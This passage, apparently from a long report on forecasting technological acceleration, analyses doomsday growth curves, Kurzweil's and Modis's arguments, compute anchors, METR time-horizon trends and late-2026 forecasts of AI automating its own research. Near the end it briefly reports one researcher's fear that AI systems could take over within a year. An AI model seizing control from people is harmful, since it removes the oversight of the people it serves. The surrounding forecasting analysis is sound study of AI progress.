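For about three decades, the formula seemed to predict population very well. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that its predictions for the 1970s and 1980s were more accurate than many demographers' projections. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still larger than the formula predicted.

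The growth rates show that the success was partly luck. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) puts the peak growth rate at just over 2 per cent a year in 1963, three years after the forecast, whereas the formula required the rate to keep rising. But the population grew faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s and was 12 per cent above the curve by 1970. The curve did not catch up until the mid-1990s, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the law was holding long after growth had stopped accelerating.

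Some slowdown was inevitable. Few populations have ever grown by more than 4 per cent a year from births alone, and the formula passes that rate in 2002. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's people, so to match the formula's growth rate in January 2026, each would have needed to have more than four babies a year. The limit on how fast people can reproduce shows that the curve had to fail well before doomsday, which two thousand years of population data could not show.

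Population growth departed from the curve before biology required it to, because people chose to have smaller families. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this possibility. This is a fair criticism of the equation, but the paper discusses the possibility at length. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, though they thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to build. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK, although no worldwide mechanism brought it down. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024).

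Von Foerster may not have meant the forecast seriously. The complexity scientist Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, considers it tongue-in-cheek. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), he argues that von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper supports him to some extent, because it says the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia. The claim about Charlemagne and Napoleon, on the other hand, assumes that better data give an increasingly precise date. The forecast is still correct as a conditional statement, but population growth did not continue as before, and nobody could have predicted that change from the fitted curve.

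### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's theory accounts for the fact that individual trends level off. As Fisher and Severini explain, under his law of accelerating returns each technology follows an S-curve, and a new, steeper S-curve takes over when the old one flattens. Together, the S-curves form continuing exponential growth. His main example is computing, where the cost of a calculation kept falling as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

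The argument's weak point is its assumption that a new technology always arrives in time to take over from one that has stopped improving. This has happened repeatedly in computing. Passenger aircraft, however, became much faster for half a century, reached jet airliner speeds around 1960, and have hardly become faster since. Concorde was faster but did not replace slower jets. A theory based on computing therefore needs an independent reason to expect the next technology to develop like computers rather than aircraft.

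Kurzweil extended the law far beyond technology. His best-known chart plots milestones from the formation of the galaxy to the computer, including the origins of life, language and writing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

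A line like this can appear even if change has not accelerated. Suppose someone lists one major event from about a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the points form a straight line. People tend to make such lists because they know far more about recent events and divide them more finely. A historian who did the same in 1900 would have found the milestones converging on 1900. Readers cannot tell real acceleration from this habit unless the chart's author has some way to judge, independently of dates, which events are important enough to include.

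Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029, after hardware became powerful enough and scientists learned how the brain works. He set the singularity at 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence when he wrote. Neither date comes from a point where a curve reaches infinity, and the 2045 date depends on the threshold he chose. If machine intelligence doubled every year, lowering that threshold to a million would bring the singularity forward by ten years.

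Kurzweil's estimate of total progress is similarly flexible. In a 2001 essay he wrote that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. If the rate doubles every ten years, counting each decade at its final rate gives that total, while counting each at its starting rate gives about 10,000. Neither figure has a clear meaning without a unit of progress, which both Kurzweil and Adams failed to supply.

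### Modis's objection

Many of Kurzweil's milestones came from Theodore Modis, who became one of his sharpest critics. Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, had published the data in 2002. He combined thirteen lists of turning points since the Big Bang into 28 milestones, treated them as equally important, and used the gaps between them to measure how fast complexity was growing.

In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), his review of Kurzweil's book, Modis objected to using this data to support a singularity because the milestones depended on judgement and many of their dates were rough. He also argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and that an S-curve described the milestones at least as well as an exponential. On his own fit, the rate of change had peaked around the end of the twentieth century and would now decline.

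Modis was right that both curves fit the data, but this undermines his forecast as well as Kurzweil's. If the S-curve is symmetrical and the present is its midpoint, as much time lies ahead as behind. Modis accepted this and concluded that the universe is roughly halfway through its life. He based this conclusion on 28 judgements about what mattered in history, which are not evidence about how long the universe will last.

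Forecasting with an S-curve also requires estimating its ceiling, which is hard while growth is still fast. Modis forecast that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent of people, but it later passed that level. He had fitted a smooth curve to a trend that seemed to be slowing, and had no independent reason to expect that more than a quarter of people would never go online. Cheap smartphones later gave many people another way to connect, much as one would expect from Kurzweil's theory.

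Kurzweil replied to Modis that his law already assumes that every individual technology levels off, which answers the charge that he had ignored S-curves. He also said that the law applies to information technology, where physical limits are still very distant. With that narrower scope, milestones such as the origin of life no longer support the law, so the evidence for it has to come from the record of information technology.

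### Later attempts to fit the curve

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the argument with different data or better statistics. Robin Hanson doubted Vinge's feedback loop but found evidence in economic history for another great acceleration. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list of turning points, and the historical sociologist Andrey Korotayev later refitted curves to both Panov's list and the milestones Kurzweil used. David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a statistical model of world output.

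| Work | Data | Curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson (2000) | World output over two million years | Several exponentials in succession | Perhaps a new growth mode within a century, with output doubling in days |
| Panov (2005) | About 20 turning points since the origin of life | Gaps that shrink by a factor of about 2.7 each time | Gaps reach zero around 2004 |
| Korotayev (2018) | Panov's list and Kurzweil's milestones | Hyperbola | Infinite rate in about 2027 and 2029 |
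| Roodman (2020) | World output since 10,000 BCE | Hyperbola with random shocks | Infinite output in 2047, as the median estimate |

Unlike the others, Hanson's result does not involve infinite growth. He divided history into growth modes, long periods of steady exponential growth separated by fairly quick transitions. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The first transition made growth about 280 times faster and the second about 60 times faster. A third transition of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson suggested that machine intelligence could cause it.

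This pattern comes from two transitions, and Hanson described it as only weak evidence. It fits the fairly steady growth of the industrial era better than a hyperbola, under which growth should have kept accelerating. But it is little help in predicting when a new mode will begin, since growth stays ordinary until then.

Korotayev was struck by how closely his two dates agreed with each other and with von Foerster's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both lists of milestones come from people writing around 2000 who had the same reasons to record recent events in more detail. Both lists would therefore tend to give a date near the time of writing. Population data do not have this bias, but population growth stopped following the curve decades ago. Korotayev took the date as a sign that the long acceleration was ending and that the pace of change would begin to fall rather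 than explode, which is much closer to Modis's conclusion than to Kurzweil's.

Roodman addressed a statistical weakness in the earlier fits. Least squares, as von Foerster used it, treats each deviation from the curve as independent. In a real economy, a plague or a war lowers output for generations, so one shock affects many later data points. Roodman's model lets shocks accumulate and produces a range of possible futures. World output has grown more slowly in recent decades than the model predicts, and Roodman did not believe that output could become infinite. He thought the result showed that the world economy was unstable over the long run and that, once the model accounted for natural resources, it might collapse as easily as explode.

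### The trouble with ancient data

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, examined the evidence for hyperbolic growth in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He found that much of it rests on estimates of ancient population that are little better than guesses. Few premodern societies held a census, and for many regions scholars had to work backwards from later figures or assume how many people the land could feed.

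Estimates of ancient output are weaker still. Economists commonly multiply the estimated population by an assumed income per person, set close to subsistence. The resulting series mostly repeats the population series and so adds little independent evidence. A curve may fit such data to within a few per cent only because the people who made the estimates assumed smooth growth.

Garfinkel argued that the case for hyperbolic growth is much weaker without the most doubtful figures. The remaining evidence is also consistent with thousands of years of slow growth, at a rate that did not clearly rise, followed by one great acceleration around the Industrial Revolution. If growth has been hyperbolic, acceleration is normal and the steady growth of the past century is the exception that needs explaining. If the Industrial Revolution was a single event, forecasters have no long-run trend of acceleration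 to extrapolate and need some other reason to expect a second one.

Part of the pattern would hold even if the ancient figures were wrong by a factor of two or three. World output has grown by several per cent a year in modern times. Growth at even 1 per cent a year multiplies output by more than 20,000 over a thousand years, so the ancient world cannot have grown at anything like modern rates for long. Growth therefore accelerated at some point, but the data do not show whether it did so gradually or in jumps.

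### Two tests on modern economies

Modern data are much better, and the economist William Nordhaus used them to look for signs of an approaching singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), first circulated in 2015. He began with a model in which the rapid fall in computer prices can make the whole economy accelerate only if firms and consumers can replace other things with computing.

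Suppose the price of computing halves. If people respond by buying two and a half times as much, computing takes a larger share of total spending. If this happens often enough, the fastest-improving part of the economy can become nearly all of it. If people buy only one and a half times as much, computing's share falls, and sectors that improve more slowly, such as housing, care and energy, increasingly determine overall growth. An economy heading for a singularity should therefore show rising shares for information technology and for capital in general, along with faster growth in productivity and wages.

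Most of Nordhaus's seven tests counted against a singularity; productivity growth, for example, had slowed. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology within capital were rising, as the hypothesis requires, but so slowly that the singularity would be about a century or more away. His tests have a clear advantage over fitted milestones because they specify in advance what should change and in which direction. They are less informative about a sudden break. If machines could do only part of most jobs until shortly before they could do the whole job, the warning signs might appear very late.

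In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth that new ideas produce by the number of researchers, adjusted for their pay. For the American economy as a whole, this productivity has halved about every 13 years. Since the 1930s the United States has increased its research effort 23-fold, while each unit of effort has become about 41 times less productive. Growth has slowed somewhat as a result, and without the extra researchers it would have nearly stopped.

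"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports the same pattern in Kurzweil's favourite case: doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The smooth exponential in chip performance looks like a process that drives itself, but companies sustained it by rapidly increasing their spending on research. The trend could end because the next improvement is physically impossible or because nobody is willing to pay for it.

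These findings suggest that φ in the equation for knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, is below 1 when the number of researchers stays fixed, meaning that existing knowledge does not help enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding more. If so, knowledge alone cannot have produced the acceleration in the historical record, and something else must have been growing too.

### What a curve can show without a cause

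Population size is the most likely cause of the acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer set out the mechanism in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. As long as each gain in food goes into a larger population, growth speeds up and the population follows von Foerster's hyperbola.

Kremer also tested the mechanism on several populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest landmasses should have ended up with the most advanced technology. By about 1500 they had, with Eurasia and Africa ahead, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Five places is a small sample, and they differed in much besides size, but the prediction could not have come from a fitted curve alone.

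A forecaster who knows the mechanism behind a trend also knows what to watch. Kremer's loop depends on people having more children when they have more food and income. When they stopped doing so in the second half of the twentieth century, anyone who knew about the loop had reason to expect the acceleration to end, even while the total population was still above von Foerster's curve. A forecaster with only the curve could not have noticed the change until the 1990s.

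A fitted curve can summarise a long record even if no mechanism explains it, and it can rule out some simple alternatives, such as growth at one constant rate throughout history. It can also make a forecaster less certain that the next century will resemble the last. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is much less trustworthy, because it depends on whatever drove past growth continuing to operate at levels nobody has seen.

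Roodman and others have suggested that AI could restore the link between economic output and the supply of new ideas. An economy cannot easily turn extra income into more human researchers, since people decide for themselves how many children to have and each child takes decades to train. It could turn extra income into more computers, and if those computers could do research, higher output would again lead to more ideas. Growth could then accelerate again, but past data on population or milestones cannot show whether machines will be able to do research, or when.

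## Dating superhuman AI by extrapolating technical trends

Forecasters who extrapolate technology usually start with something that machines already have in some measure, such as computing speed. They estimate how much of it a human-level machine would need, measure how much current machines have, and work out when the trend will close the gap. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, then:

waiting time = log₂(amount needed ÷ amount available) × doubling time

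A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, so it closes in 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years, and in 10 if it doubles every year. The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so even large errors in the requirement may not matter much. Underestimating it by a factor of ten makes the forecast only about 3.3 doublings too early. Choosing the wrong quantity is more serious, because machines might have plenty of it and still lack human abilities.

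### Matching the brain's hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a well-known estimate of this kind in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

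The hardware arrived when Moravec had predicted. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. But nobody has made one of these cards as intelligent as a person, and companies train the leading AI models on many thousands of more powerful chips. Moravec's estimate covered the computing power needed to run a mind, but not the work of finding the right program. He expected software to keep up because AI had tended to improve as researchers got faster machines. Kurzweil's date of 2029 also depended partly on hardware.

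In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, considered what would happen after machines reached the human level. In his model, a fixed yearly budget buys machine researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the next year's budget buys more of them. If their speed first doubles in four years, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one, and so on, until they reach what he called the "infinity point" after eight years.

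Solomonoff's model assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. In chip-making, however, sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers. Later modellers kept his feedback loop but added a term for the rising difficulty of research. The eight years also start only when human-level machines exist, so forecasters need another method to estimate when that will be.

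### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of training a human-level system as well as running one. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the computation needed to train an AI. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ over the roughly billion seconds a person spends growing up, and training might need only that many. It might instead need as many as evolution used to produce the brain, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ by adding up the activity of all nervous systems over a billion years. Most of her other anchors fell between these two. She weighted the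 anchors, projected the price of computing, the growth of spending and the efficiency of algorithms, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ calculations in 2022 without producing transformative AI. This counts against the lowest anchor, but Cotra had given it only 5 per cent of the weight. Her assumption about algorithms mattered more. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that it had been halving about every eight months. Algorithms alone would close a tenfold gap in about eight years with a halving time of two and a half years, and in a little over two years with a halving time of eight months.

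Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, partly because she had come to think AI that could automate research would be enough to transform the world. Her report is still useful for showing which assumptions matter, but its anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, so they cannot narrow the date much on their own.

### The length of tasks

Many forecasters now extrapolate what AI systems can do instead of the computing power behind them. This is usually difficult because models quickly reach full marks on each test, and their scores on the next, harder test are not comparable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a common scale by measuring how long tasks take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR used this scale to combine three sets of tasks, ranging from those that take a second to problems on which experts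 make progress over eight hours.

Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) describes how METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. Because models fail more often as tasks get longer, METR fits a curve to each model's success rate by task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may spend far less than an hour on each.

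The newsletter Understanding AI gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a revised set of tasks, it estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Other estimates since then have been close to four months.

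METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that most of the original tasks take people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed 50 per cent of the time is longer than nearly all the tasks tested. The estimate then depends on a handful of tasks, and one more success or failure can change it by many hours.

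The table starts from 16 hours and shows how long it would take to reach three longer horizons.

| Target horizon | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Five working years (10,000 hours) | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 65 months |

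The forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox argues that it makes little difference whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. At four months per doubling, that difference shifts the date by less than two months. Raising the target horizon from a month to five years matters more, adding almost two years at the same pace.

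Nobody knows which row corresponds to a machine that can replace a researcher. A person who can do a one-year project can usually do a two-year project, so perhaps a machine with the right general skills would have no finite horizon. In that case, the doublings would have to get shorter. If the first took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working year in 21 months instead of 28, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. The data cover too short a period and are too noisy to distinguish this curve from a plain exponential.

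Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised METR's careful choice of tasks but rejected human time as a measure of difficulty, because models still failed at things people find trivial, such as marking the r's in "strawberry". Tasks that take people longer are harder for models within METR's own collection, but it is unclear whether this also holds for jobs outside software, which have vaguer goals and involve other people. METR acknowledged that its tasks were cleaner than most real work, and Second Thoughts concluded that METR's original study provided little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts.

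*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the faster trend, sets out three possibilities: models can master these tests without becoming AGI, the rapid pace slows in 2026–27, or AGI arrives in the late 2020s. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) confirms that the faster trend is not limited to METR's tasks. Epoch fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data that had been held back. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single new technique could raise the pace once without causing further acceleration.

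### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to combine such trends with the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Its month-by-month scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding in early 2027, then AI research, and becoming superintelligent by the end of the year. At publication, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, although his median was 2028.

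The group's later forecasts use three milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is an AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

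The first two describe what a company would prefer if it had to choose. They are clearer than "human-level AI", but outsiders may find it hard to tell when a company has reached them.

In December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model. It gave dates several years later than the group's earlier 2025 models had, mainly because it assumed a smaller speed-up of AI research before machines could do all the coding. The table shows how the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have moved since then.

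| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder would need. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines effective compute as a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new AI model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms are twice as efficient, its effective compute is four times as large.

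*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four reasons for its earlier dates. It adopts METR's revised tasks, adds the newest models, and shortens the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. The fourth reason is that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one. This threshold is a judgement that cannot be derived from the trend, and at four months per doubling, lowering it brings the date forward by about six months.

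Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the group had called METR's series the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. By August the group wanted alternatives, because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they added two other ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

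A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo put uplift in August 2026 at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Since a useless tool has an uplift of 1, he extrapolated the excess over 1, which he thought was doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028. If uplift in August 2026 was really 1.2, the excess starts at 0.2 and the forecast is a year later.

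The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging, but they were still very uncertain. Lifland put the chance of the Automated Coder arriving at 10 per cent by June 2027 and 90 per cent by October 2070.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Current uplift is hard to measure. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR began a larger experiment that August with newer tools, and the results suggested that AI made work 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. In February, METR (2026) warned that these figures were probably too low. Many developers had refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and they were likely to be the ones who gained most from it.

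Surveys can include everyone, but they depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) reported in May that respondents thought AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and about three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Records of code avoid this bias, but they measure output rather than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code as before, and added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated that if the code were as good as before and researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula would give a total gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The gain is smaller than eightfold because the other half of the job does not speed up.

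Even a reliable figure for productivity would not show how fast AI is improving, because progress also needs computing power for experiments. If researchers' work and computing power contributed equally, then by the same formula a 2.8-fold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7. The equal split is only an illustration, but it shows how programmers can feel that their tools have transformed their work while AI progress speeds up much less.

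### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's most ambitious attempt to measure the pace directly took place inside Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on training, algorithms, staffing and unreleased models. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

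METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times.

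METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This attribution is much less secure than the rest of the finding. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which rules out the most obvious alternative, but it had no comparable company working without AI and thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls, staff using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

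The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included and how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index is also weighted towards tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest.

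Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and did so extensively, so outsiders cannot see most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. They can still see METR's conclusions, its main results from the index, and descriptions of the data it received. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and the redactions covered its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

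Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

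Anthropic's earlier public estimates were lower. In August it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and noting that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The difference between "not yet two" and "about two" is well within the uncertainty of either estimate, so METR's report is better evidence that progress has accelerated than that it passed a particular threshold in the autumn.

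In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable about the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

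### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

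Their main evidence was METR's estimate, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Eighty per cent of the way from 1 to 1.9 is about the same figure. The speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, and in August Kokotajlo had put the chance of one at least that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

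| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (skill at choosing ideas and experiments) along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
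| A simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software-only explosion | during 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these six dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate, on what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity, or on Anthropic's figures for automation. Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, but it used its own models to make the ratings. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its measures exaggerate recent progress, most of the dates would shift together.

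The earliest date has another problem. The forecasters ran many simulations with different assumptions and kept only those that produced a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Even their most aggressive forecast had given that outcome a probability of less than 4 per cent, so the remaining simulations tended to contain assumptions that also made later progress very fast. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They examined several possible reasons the model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that their hurried analysis might contain errors.

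The true acceleration could also be at the bottom of METR's plausible range. If Anthropic is progressing 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the speed-up from AI is about 1.24, much closer to earlier forecasts.

A doubling of the pace also does not show that the loop can sustain itself. If each gain in speed led to another half as large, as in Walsh's series, the pace could double and then stop rising. METR's result is therefore compatible with Naam's September calculation that the loop was still several times too weak to sustain itself, although he did not have the unreleased data. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

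In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said it was too early to tell whether Mythos marked a new trend or a single jump from unusually large training compute. METR's access to later models makes the single-jump explanation less likely. Public benchmark scores alone would not have ruled it out, because those models had not been released.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but worried that people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was more alarmed and thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

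These dates also depend on companies continuing at full speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and Lifland and colleagues published their forecast partly to argue for a pause. If companies or governments agreed to pause, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the forecast would remain untested.

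## Surveys of experts since 1964

Forecasters who extend technical trends still have to use judgement, for example when deciding how long a task a machine must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer. Survey researchers have asked experts directly for their judgement about very capable machines since the early 1960s.

Nobody has seen machines overtake people at everything, so researchers who predict when it will happen cannot learn from past cases, as doctors learn to predict recovery times by watching patients recover and seeing where earlier guesses were wrong. The quality of a researcher's prediction therefore depends on the reasons behind it, which most surveys do not collect.

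### How many opinions become one year

Survey researchers usually ask each person for a few points on a probability curve, such as the years by which the event has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening. They then combine the curves in one of two ways. The table shows three imaginary respondents.

| Year | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 2% | 24% |
| 2050 | 80% | 50% | 5% | 45% |
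| 2060 | 90% | 60% | 6% | 52% |
| 2150 | 99% | 95% | 50% | 81% |

One method takes the year in which each person's probability reaches 50 per cent and reports the median, which here is 2050. The other averages the probabilities for each year and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent, here about 2057. If C decided that the event was impossible, the first method would still give 2050, but the second would give 2060. Neither result shows that A and C are 120 years apart. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines such questions of method for the largest series of AI surveys.

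### The RAND study

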